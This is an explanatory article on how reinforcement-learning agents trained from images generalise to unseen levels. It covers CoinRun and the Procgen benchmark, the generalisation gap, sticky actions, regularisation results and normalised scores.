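# Generalisation benchmarks for reinforcement learning from pixels, and the observational-overfitting problem

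## Training levels, test levels and the generalisation gap

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action. Its environment, which may be a video game or a simulated robot, then moves to a new situation and issues a number, the reward. The cycle repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the character dies or reaches the goal. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy: it gives each available action a probability, depending on what the agent currently perceives. The rewards of one episode add up to the return, and training adjusts the policy so that the average return rises. (Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, while test scores usually give the plain sum.)

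Generalisation benchmarks measure how well an agent that learns from images performs in levels or scenes it did not see in training. A level is one fixed instance of an environment, such as a particular maze or arrangement of platforms and monsters. These agents often perform poorly in new levels, even ones of the same kind as the training levels, whereas people who have learned a game can play new levels with little trouble.

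### Images and what lies behind them

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of the level and must reach a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. The agent's observation at each time step is a 64 × 64 image with a red, green and blue intensity for each pixel, or 12,288 values in all. The latent state is the set of facts that determine what happens next and what earns reward, such as the character's position, its falling speed and the monsters' direction of movement.

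An observation can contain less information than the latent state. A still image does not show which way a monster is moving, so many agents receive the last few frames stacked together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, assume that three consecutive images are enough to reconstruct the state. An observation also contains a great deal that the state does not. In their example, an agent learns to drive from camera images. The style of the buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people at the roadside all change the images but, in their view, should not change the driving, although the people arguably matter. Anything visible that is irrelevant to the task is a distractor. The agent has only the reward to learn from, so if part of the background happens to correlate with success in training, the agent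 may base its actions on it. This failure is known as observational overfitting.

A convolutional network turns pixels into action probabilities. It slides small filters across the image, so the same filter responds to a spike wherever it appears, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Two such networks recur in the benchmarks. Nature-CNN is small, with three convolutional layers. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and uses residual blocks, which add their input back to their output to make deep networks easier to train.

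The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeatedly runs the current policy for a while and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. It then makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of the good actions and lowering that of the bad ones. Several passes over the same data can change a policy far too much, so PPO clips the change. With the common setting of 0.2, if an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well, raising its probability beyond 0.12 no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

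Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried ten alterations, including cropping, shifting the picture within a larger empty frame, masking a small patch and changing the colours. They applied the same alteration to every frame in a stack, since a shift that differed from frame to frame would look like motion. Training on the same scene in many colours is meant to stop the network relying on colour. This helps only if colour is irrelevant to the task, so choosing an alteration requires an assumption about what matters in the task.

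### Testing on the training game

For years researchers trained an agent on a game and then reported its score on the same game. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, this would be an elementary mistake. The practice stems partly from reinforcement learning's formal setup, which Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) describe as continual learning in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent gathers as much reward as it can from one environment, and there is no separate test stage. The main benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, was also designed for a different kind of generality. It offers dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, and the challenge was to build one algorithm that could learn any of them. The challenge did not include playing levels the agent had not practised.

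Regularisation techniques keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that these techniques went largely unused in reinforcement learning because they have no visible benefit when the training and test sets are identical.

Atari games made the problem worse because they are almost entirely deterministic. The original console had no source of randomness, so every game starts in the same state and the same button presses always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm built to do this. It stores the histories it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally deviating at random to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had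 beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was sticky actions, in which the emulator carries out the agent's new action with probability 0.75 at each time step and repeats the previous one with probability 0.25. A memorised sequence of 100 presses, each different from the one before, then has less than one chance in a trillion of being executed exactly as memorised. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. The scores of the deep Q-network (DQN), a learning agent that reads the screen, changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Having the agent idle for a random number of steps at the start is less effective, because the game is still deterministic afterwards and methods like the Brute still perform well.

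Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, catch agents that memorise a sequence of moves without using the screen. They don't catch an agent that uses the screen to memorise what to do at each position in a particular maze, because it still recognises the maze when a repeated action leaves it one square off. Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of memorising in small grid mazes where the best possible return was 2.1. Agents with convolutional networks that trained on only 10 mazes scored 2.1 on those and −0.1 on new mazes, while agents that trained on 10,000 scored 2.1 on both. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, with even odds, separately for every training maze. This left no general rule to learn, yet agents still scored 2.1 on 100 such training mazes and 2.0 on 1,000.

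Sticky actions did little to prevent or detect this memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues used them during training, the agents could still fit the random mazes. When they used them only for evaluation, agents that failed on new mazes kept their high scores on the old ones. These are toy mazes, and the numbers may not carry over to richer games, but the reasoning does, because noise in the actions changes the path through a level without changing the level. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even a noisy environment needs separate training and test levels.

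### Contexts and the gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this separation. Reinforcement-learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for rewards. The survey builds on the contextual Markov decision process, which splits the state into two parts, $(s', c)$. While $s'$ changes from moment to moment, the context $c$ is drawn at the start of an episode and fixed until its end. The context may influence where the episode starts, how the world responds to actions, what earns reward and how the state appears as an image, but the set of available actions is the same in every context.

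The context determines the level. When an algorithm generates the levels, the context is the random seed, the number from which the algorithm builds a level. In other benchmarks, the context is a list of settings such as background colour, camera angle or friction.

An experimenter picks a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $\mathbf{R}(\pi, C)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ when the context comes from the set $C$. The generalisation gap is then

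$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

In practice, both terms are averages over a finite number of episodes. Training optimises only the first term. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a gap typically opens even if the training contexts are a fair sample from the test distribution, because the sample is finite. A policy can do well on 200 particular levels through skills that work anywhere or by exploiting quirks of those levels, and its training return does not show which.

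Nearly all the benchmarks measure the second term zero-shot, meaning the agent plays the test levels with no further training. This is stricter than some earlier practice, such as a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games that allowed an agent a million time steps of additional training at test time. An agent with a memory may still adapt within a single episode, say by detecting that the floor is slippery, so long as its network weights stay fixed.

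### Same generator or a different one

A test is in-distribution if its levels are new but come from the same generator as the training levels, with the same settings. It is out-of-distribution if the levels come from a different generator or from settings not used in training. Recent work often reports both. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) defines one set of contexts for training, one for testing inside the training range and one for testing beyond it.

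When several settings vary, a test can fall outside the training distribution through new combinations of values or through new values. Kirk and colleagues imagine a simulator in which training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity held at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction held at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has seen only separately, while a test with friction at 0.2 uses a value outside the training range. Both are out-of-distribution in the sense used here, since the training generator could produce neither, but the second is much harder. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to cope with unseen values unless the designer builds in some prior knowledge, for example about which features can vary. A poor score on such a test may therefore reflect missing information more than a poor algorithm.

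What changes between levels matters just as much. The layout may change, with different platforms, walls or starting positions. The appearance may change while the latent state and its rules stay the same, as when the same robot has a new background. The rules or goals may also change, as when gravity weakens or the reward moves from one object to another. Of the 55 environments the survey counts, 42 vary the layout or other aspects of the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and many vary several at once. Kirk and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to convenience, because repainting a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

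The possible causes of a drop in return depend on what changed between training and test. If only the appearance changed, the right action in every latent state is the same as before, so any new failure comes from how the agent reads the image. A new layout also requires new decisions, so a drop may come from misreading the scene or from planning badly in it. With a new goal, two identical images can require opposite actions, and no agent can succeed reliably unless its input indicates which goal applies. Benchmarks that generate everything from one random seed tend to vary layout and appearance together. Kirk and colleagues object to this design because the experimenter can vary only the number of training levels.

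### Two agents compared

Suppose a game pays 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, as CoinRun does in the experiments of *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An average return of 9.5 then means success in 95% of episodes. Take two invented agents:

| | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Agent B | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

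Agent B is the worse agent because it reaches the goal less often on both the training levels and new ones. Anyone who compared the agents only by the gap in the last column would still choose it, because its gap is by far the smaller.

The gap can also shrink without any improvement on new levels. If regularisation lowered A's training return to 7.0 and left its return on new levels at 6.0, the gap would fall from 3.5 to 1.0. Differences in difficulty between training and held-out levels also distort the gap. If the held-out levels happen to be easier, they can hide overfitting completely.

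Kirk and colleagues see a use for the gap. Benchmark games seldom resemble the task a user cares about, and B's training return is at least a reasonable guide to how B will do elsewhere, which a cautious user might value more than an extra half point of return. They would still put the test return first and use the gap to break ties, or when predictability matters more than the average return. For A and B, that means reporting both the training and test returns, which readers can use to calculate the gap but could not recover from the gap alone. A policy that presses buttons at random would probably have a gap near zero, smaller than either agent's. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends reporting that policy's return on both sets of levels as a floor.

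## CoinRun: how many training levels an agent needs

The size of the gap depends heavily on how many levels an agent trains on. Zhang and colleagues measured this in grid mazes where two objects add 1 point each, two others subtract 1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode. Their standard convolutional networks could memorise 1,000 mazes with randomly flipped rewards, but on 10,000 such mazes they averaged only 1.2 of a possible 2.1, while larger convolutional networks averaged 1.6. The larger networks, which could memorise more, also did better on new mazes. After training on 100 mazes with the ordinary rewards, they scored 1.4 on new ones, compared with 1.2 for the standard networks and 0.9 for fully connected networks. Fully connected networks have no filters that slide across the image, so they must learn what an object such as a bomb means separately for each square it can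 occupy. These figures are for an empty room, and agents needed more training levels in mazes with winding corridors.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four arcade games and tested whether skills learned on generated levels carried over to human-designed ones. In their version of *Zelda*, agents trained on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on it and at most 0.07 on the other four, where random play scores about 0. In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, agents trained only on the hardest generated levels never won. When the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, agents learned to win 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones. One of those has a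 river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers had no clear explanation for the failures on the other four. On the fifth human-designed level of *Zelda*, agents trained on unlimited generated levels scored at most 0.96, while agents trained on just the other four human-designed levels scored 1.91. Transfer was better in Solarfox, where an agent trained on generated levels took between 45% and 76% of the points available on the human-designed ones, though this result comes from a single training run.

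### The game

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs right to reach a coin, so that existing algorithms could master it given enough levels and training. A low score on new levels is therefore unlikely to mean that the game is too difficult. The coin is the only source of reward, so the results below are success rates. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Because the coin is always at the far right, the success rate cannot distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that just runs right. Later experimenters moved the coin to test which of these agents had learned.

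The generator builds each level from a seed, first picking a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so an experimenter can set the exact number of training levels and still have plenty of new ones for testing.

To time its jumps, an agent must know how fast the character is moving. Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares into the upper left corner of every image to encode the horizontal and vertical velocity, instead of stacking frames. Agents learned fastest this way. When agents had to infer the velocity from stacked frames or with a memory, the results followed the same pattern but success on new levels was lower, so the published curves show CoinRun under favourable conditions.

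CoinRun later became one of the sixteen games in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), and researchers still use it. For example, *ARROW* (2026) builds a sequence of training tasks from variants of the game, including one without decorative backgrounds.

### From 100 levels to an unlimited supply

In the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO, each for 256 million time steps. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and measured each success rate over 10,000 episodes. They followed this procedure for both the small Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the average success rates in per cent. These results are from 2018, and later methods have improved on them.

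| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
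| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 98.14 | 97.51 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

Nature-CNN agents trained on 100 levels completed those levels almost every time, but completed only 67% of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and some even at 16,000. This surprised them because earlier work on transfer had used far fewer training levels. They report no success rate for a random policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the 67% reflects skill rather than easy levels.

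An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, so 256 million steps make roughly 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 training levels therefore plays each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each about 160 times. When they released the game, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that agents see each level thousands to millions of times, which is more than these figures imply. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels practically never plays the same one twice, so its training levels are as new to it as its test levels, and its success rates on the two should agree. For Nature-CNN they differ by 0.8 points, which suggests that a difference of about a point in this table means little. The gap at 16,000 levels, 1.7 points, is not much larger.

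With 16,000 training levels, overfitting is no longer the small network's main problem. It fails in 11% of episodes even on levels it has practised, and with an unlimited supply of levels it still succeeds in only about 90%. IMPALA-CNN, a deeper network, does slightly better than that on new levels after training on only 2,000, so the choice of network made up for a very large number of levels. With 100 training levels, the two networks do equally well on new levels, so the deeper network seems to need a certain variety of levels before its depth helps.

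Cobbe and colleagues also tried IMPALA-Large, which has five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many filters in each layer. It did better again, both with 500 levels and with unlimited levels, but further increases in size brought diminishing returns. As in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, more capacity to memorise did not make the agents worse on new levels. Other researchers later tried much larger networks, built for classifying photographs, on CoinRun.

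Cobbe and colleagues prefer to compare networks by training them on a fixed set of levels. They accept learning speed on unlimited levels as a reasonable proxy for generalisation, since an agent cannot overfit to levels it never sees again. However, a well-chosen learning rate, for instance, may speed up learning without improving generalisation. They proposed 500 training levels as a shared benchmark, a set small enough for their plain agents to overfit badly.

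### Regularisation on 500 levels

On those 500 levels, the plain IMPALA-CNN agent succeeded in 99% of training episodes and 80% of episodes on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with four techniques from supervised learning:

- An L2 penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squares of the network's weights and so keeps them small. A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 worked best.
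- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. It worked best when each unit had a 10% chance of being off.
- Masking covers several rectangles of the image with random colours, a form of data augmentation.
- Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Those statistics vary from batch to batch, which adds some noise.

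All four improved success on new levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. The researchers also made play less predictable in two ways. In one test, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at a fixed rate. In the other, they raised PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The entropy of a policy $\pi$ in a given situation is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely.

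Added randomness helped more than any of the four other techniques, and both ways of adding it helped about equally. The comparison is slightly uneven because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and the L2 agents for 256 million. Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in games that are already unpredictable. Randomness may help because an occasional unplanned jump puts the character where its own policy would never have taken it, so the agent experiences a wider range of situations within the same 500 levels. This is compatible with the finding that sticky actions do not stop agents from memorising mazes. Randomness during training also raised test scores a little in those experiments.

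An agent that combined the L2 penalty, masking and batch normalisation did only slightly better than agents that used one of them, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that all three address much the same weakness. They had little success combining added randomness with the other techniques, and did not know why.

Another study casts doubt on even the small gain from the combination. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, trained agents on the same 500 levels but tested them only on new levels of the highest difficulty. Adding dropout to agents that already had the L2 penalty and masking lowered success on these new levels, and adding batch normalisation lowered it further.

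They blame the noise that both techniques inject into the network. In supervised learning, the training images stay the same whatever the network does, but a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data. If dropout disables the units that recognise a pit, the character may fall in, and the agent learns nothing about the rest of the level. Noise also interferes with PPO's update, which divides an action's current probability by its probability at the time the agent acted. If different units are off in the two calculations, the ratio changes even though the policy has not. The noise also makes the agent's estimates of future reward less reliable.

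Igl and colleagues therefore switched the noise off while the agent played and while it estimated future reward, and used it only in part of the policy update. This reduced the damage from dropout but did not remove it. Their agents beat those with only the L2 penalty and masking when they combined the method with an information bottleneck, a layer that penalises the network for passing on more information about the image than it needs to choose an action. The success of random actions casts some doubt on the worry about episodes ending early, since random actions must also send characters into pits. The argument about PPO's ratio has more direct support, because Igl and colleagues measured how far the updated policy strayed from the one that had played, and it strayed less with the noise off.

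Dropout and the L2 penalty also helped deep Q-networks. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained these agents on an Atari game's default mode and tested them on its other built-in modes. In a mode of *Space Invaders* where the protective shields slide from side to side, agents trained on the default mode scored 259, while agents trained directly on that mode scored 754. Regularisation produced more general features, which helped mainly when the agents went on to train in the new mode. Atari games have fewer than ten variants each on average, far too few to plot a curve like CoinRun's.

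### How the number varies between games

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their experiment with RandomMazes, in which the agent must find the goal of a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide while seeing only the 9 × 9 cells around it. They added memory to IMPALA-CNN so that the agent could keep track of where it had been. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, a gap of almost 12 points, whereas CoinRun's gap had practically closed with that many levels. The gap in RandomMazes fell to about 1 point at 64,000 mazes and vanished at 128,000.

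RandomMazes looks much simpler than CoinRun because every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. The images contain no decoration, so the agents must have overfitted to the layouts. CoinRun's levels differ in both artwork and layout, and we cannot tell from its success rates how much each contributes to the generalisation gap.

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, studied the same question in *Super Mario Bros.* They trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. Agents with an extra reward for collecting coins and power-ups won 20.2% of new levels after training on 100 and 85.5% after training on 50,000. Agents with an extra reward for killing enemies peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and dropped to 68.0% with 50,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with 50,000 levels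 had less practice on each. The paper suggests that fighting may take more practice than running or collecting. Its win rates are not comparable with CoinRun's success rates, because it counts a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a 17% chance of success on each attempt would win 84% of levels under this rule.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, performance on the training set generally falls as the set grows, because the same network has more examples to fit. Cobbe and colleagues found a different pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered over a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack, so it again had a memory. It trained for 2 billion steps.

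| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |

The training score falls as the number of training levels increases to 1,600, as it would in supervised learning. Beyond that it rises, and agents trained on 409,600 levels get a higher training score than agents trained on 100, despite having played each level far less often. RandomMazes shows a milder version of this effect, with training success rising from 92% on 1,000 mazes to 99% on 16,000.

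Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, meaning that a random mix of easy and hard levels teaches skills in a useful order without deliberate ordering. An agent that cannot yet jump well earns little reward on hard levels and so learns little from them, but it can collect coins on easy ones. If there are only a few easy levels, it can memorise a route through each, which doesn't help on other levels. With thousands, memorising becomes impractical, and the agent has to learn general skills such as jumping and avoiding monsters. Those skills then earn it reward on harder training levels, where it can learn more. Supervised learning differs in that the network sees the correct answer to every example from the start, however hard the example is.

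The rise may partly reflect faster learning, because the agents in the table were still improving when training on CoinRun-Platforms stopped at 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off only after about 6 billion steps, at around 20 points.

Tan, Wang and Wang confirmed in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024) that agents progress from easy levels to hard ones. They rebuilt the Procgen games so that they could set features such as the number of sections in a CoinRun level, drew all types of level with equal probability, and tracked an agent's progress on each type. Scores rose first on the easy types and later on the hard ones. The training loss, which indicates how much the agent still has to correct, was concentrated on levels of medium difficulty and moved towards harder ones as training went on. But most of the agent's experience came from hard levels,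 even early on, when it learned little from them.

When Tan and colleagues removed certain types of CoinRun level from training, learning stalled, as the curriculum explanation predicts if those levels prepare the agent for harder ones. Removing a different group improved the overall score, perhaps because those levels were too hard for the agent to learn much from. The experiments did not vary the size of the training set, so they support the existence of a curriculum but do not test whether it explains the rising scores in CoinRun-Platforms.

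## Procgen: sixteen generated games and their test protocol

CoinRun is only one game, and agents needed many more levels to generalise in another, RandomMazes. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues therefore built Procgen, a set of sixteen games that each generate their own levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They wanted the variety of the Atari collection with an unlimited supply of new levels in every game. Procgen measures both generalisation and sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given number of time steps. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a NeurIPS 2020 competition that used Procgen to measure both.

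Four of the games are platformers (CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper), three are shooters (StarPilot, BossFight and Plunder), and four take place in mazes or caves (Maze, Heist, Chaser and CaveFlyer). The other five are Miner, Leaper, Dodgeball, FruitBot and BigFish. All sixteen give the agent a 64 × 64 colour image and the same 15 actions, so the same agent code runs on every game. Each action is a combination of buttons, and some actions do nothing in some games.

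The seed determines the layout, artwork, background, object positions and enemy spawn times. Nothing random happens after that. Even in Chaser, a game similar to *Ms. Pac-Man*, the enemies' seemingly random moves depend on the seed.

### What a new level asks for

In Heist, the agent must steal a gem from a maze blocked by coloured locks. Keys in three colours lie around the maze, and each opens the lock of its own colour. The top right corner of the screen shows which keys the agent holds. Each level has a different maze, with the locks and keys in different places, so a memorised route won't work in a new level. If the gem is behind a red lock and the red key is behind a blue one, the agent must fetch the blue key first, even if the red lock is closer. The colours may be reversed in the next level, and an agent that has only learned to go for blue will then fail.

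In Miner, a robot collects diamonds in a field of dirt and boulders, digging wherever it moves. Digging can leave boulders and diamonds unsupported, so that they fall and roll off one another, and the game ends if one lands on the robot. The robot earns a small reward for each diamond and a larger one for leaving through the exit once it has them all. Each level has roughly the same number of boulders and diamonds in different positions, so the agent has to find a new digging order and predict what will fall.

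In BigFish, the agent is a small fish that grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one. A level has almost no layout and consists of which fish appear, when and where, so the agent mostly needs to judge the widths of other fish and avoid the larger ones.

Procgen's version of CoinRun is considerably harder than the original because it no longer shows the character's velocity in the image, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most of the games need little or no memory. Agents that saw only the current frame generally did about as well as agents with four stacked frames or a built-in memory, so the standard agents use neither.

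### The protocol

Every game has an easy and a hard mode, which differ in the range of levels the generator produces. Difficulty varies widely within each mode, and *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows an easy-mode level that is harder than a hard-mode one.

To measure generalisation in hard mode, Cobbe and colleagues train an agent on 500 levels for 200 million time steps. For easy mode, they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps. In both modes, the test is zero-shot and in-distribution: the agent plays levels from the game's full distribution with no further training. That distribution includes the training levels, but they are so few that they rarely appear in the test. To measure sample efficiency, Cobbe and colleagues also train on the full distribution.

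Training on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor in hard mode and 3 in easy mode. One run of all sixteen games takes about 384 hours in hard mode and 48 in easy mode, which helps explain why easy mode is popular. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the easy setting as common practice. Its agents train on the first 200 levels of each game, and their final scores are averages over 100 episodes. If every run uses the same 200 levels, repeating the run shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on those particular levels. The original CoinRun experiments captured both sources of variation because they used a new set of levels for each repetition.

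### Normalised return

The games pay out on different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each game's average return $R$ before averaging across games:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

$R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with its observations masked out, which shows how much an agent can score without seeing the game. This policy can do better than random button presses because training can still teach it which buttons tend to earn reward. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10, the blind policy averages 5, so it reaches the coin in about half of all levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

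For eleven games, the highest possible return was obvious and became $R_{\max}$. For Chaser, Climber and CaveFlyer, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the most an agent could earn in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps of training, which looked close to optimal. These are the constants for five of the games:

| Game | Easy $R_{\min}$ | Easy $R_{\max}$ | Hard $R_{\min}$ | Hard $R_{\max}$ |
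|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 20 |
| BigFish | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Climber | 2 | 12.6 | 1 | 12.6 |

Heist shows how much difference the conversion can make. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels that all had the same background. The agents averaged 8.82 on those levels and 4.07 on new levels with that background. The normalised returns are

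$$\frac{8.82 - 3.5}{10 - 3.5} = 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4.07 - 3.5}{10 - 3.5} = 0.09.$$

The agents keep about a ninth of their normalised return on new levels. In raw points they keep almost half, because a policy that sees nothing would earn 3.5. A normalised return is negative when an agent scores below that policy. Agents that also practised on recoloured and cropped images throughout training averaged 1.47 points on new Heist levels, or −0.31 after normalisation.

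Procgen's main score is the mean of the normalised returns from its sixteen games. In easy mode, an extra half point of raw return adds 0.077 to an agent's normalised score in Heist but only 0.013 in BigFish, so the same raw difference affects the mean more in Heist.

The upper constants are not always attainable. Cobbe and colleagues believed that agents could solve more than 99% of levels in every game, but OpenAI reports in the code's notes that about 7% of Jumper levels end after a single action, nearly always with no reward, because the character starts on top of an obstacle or the goal. A perfect agent would therefore average only a little over 9.3 in Jumper, where $R_{\max}$ is 10. A few Miner levels are also impossible to complete. OpenAI chose not to fix these faults so that new results would stay comparable with published ones.

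### Levels, networks and algorithms

In their largest experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, in hard mode for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the benchmark that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalise at all.

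Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels for the standard test because generalisation begins at around that number. The gap between training and test performance therefore depends partly on this choice, and the same agent might show almost no gap after training on 10,000 levels. With 500 levels, PPO overfitted heavily in most games. A few games had a small gap only because the agents also did badly on the training levels.

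In many games, the training score rose once the training set passed a certain size, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. Cobbe and colleagues again credit an implicit curriculum, in which skills from easier levels help with harder ones. They also trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games, including Heist and CoinRun. After 200 million steps, the average return was still 0 in all eight. They had chosen levels on which random play almost never finds a reward, so these results are weak evidence about typical levels. But they do show that an agent can fail on its only training level because it never comes across the reward, and more varied levels would give it easier places to start.

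The researchers then compared four networks, three of which were versions of IMPALA-CNN with the standard number of filters in each layer, twice as many and four times as many. Each filter takes input from every filter in the layer before it, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, and the widest network had about sixteen times as many as the standard one. The wider networks learned faster on the full distribution and scored higher on new levels after training on 500, though some games benefited more than others. Extra capacity had also helped on new levels in CoinRun and the grid mazes, even though it makes the training levels easier to memorise.

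The fourth network, the small Nature-CNN, almost completely failed to train. This is surprising because it had solved about 90% of levels in the original CoinRun when trained on an unlimited supply of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that small networks struggle with levels as diverse as Procgen's. They also trained Nature-CNN at the learning rate of the standard IMPALA-CNN, and a rate chosen for Nature-CNN might have helped. Researchers who use Nature-CNN on Procgen because it is the usual network for Atari may get low scores that have little to do with their algorithm.

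Rainbow, an extended version of the deep Q-network, learned almost nothing with its default settings. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that such varied levels made its updates too noisy, so they ran eight copies in parallel and averaged their updates, which helped a great deal. Rainbow then clearly beat PPO in several games, but PPO was much more consistent across the sixteen, and the researchers could not explain Rainbow's failures. They ran this comparison only on the full distribution of levels, so it measures sample efficiency and does not show which algorithm overfits less to a fixed set of levels.

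### One unchanging sequence of levels

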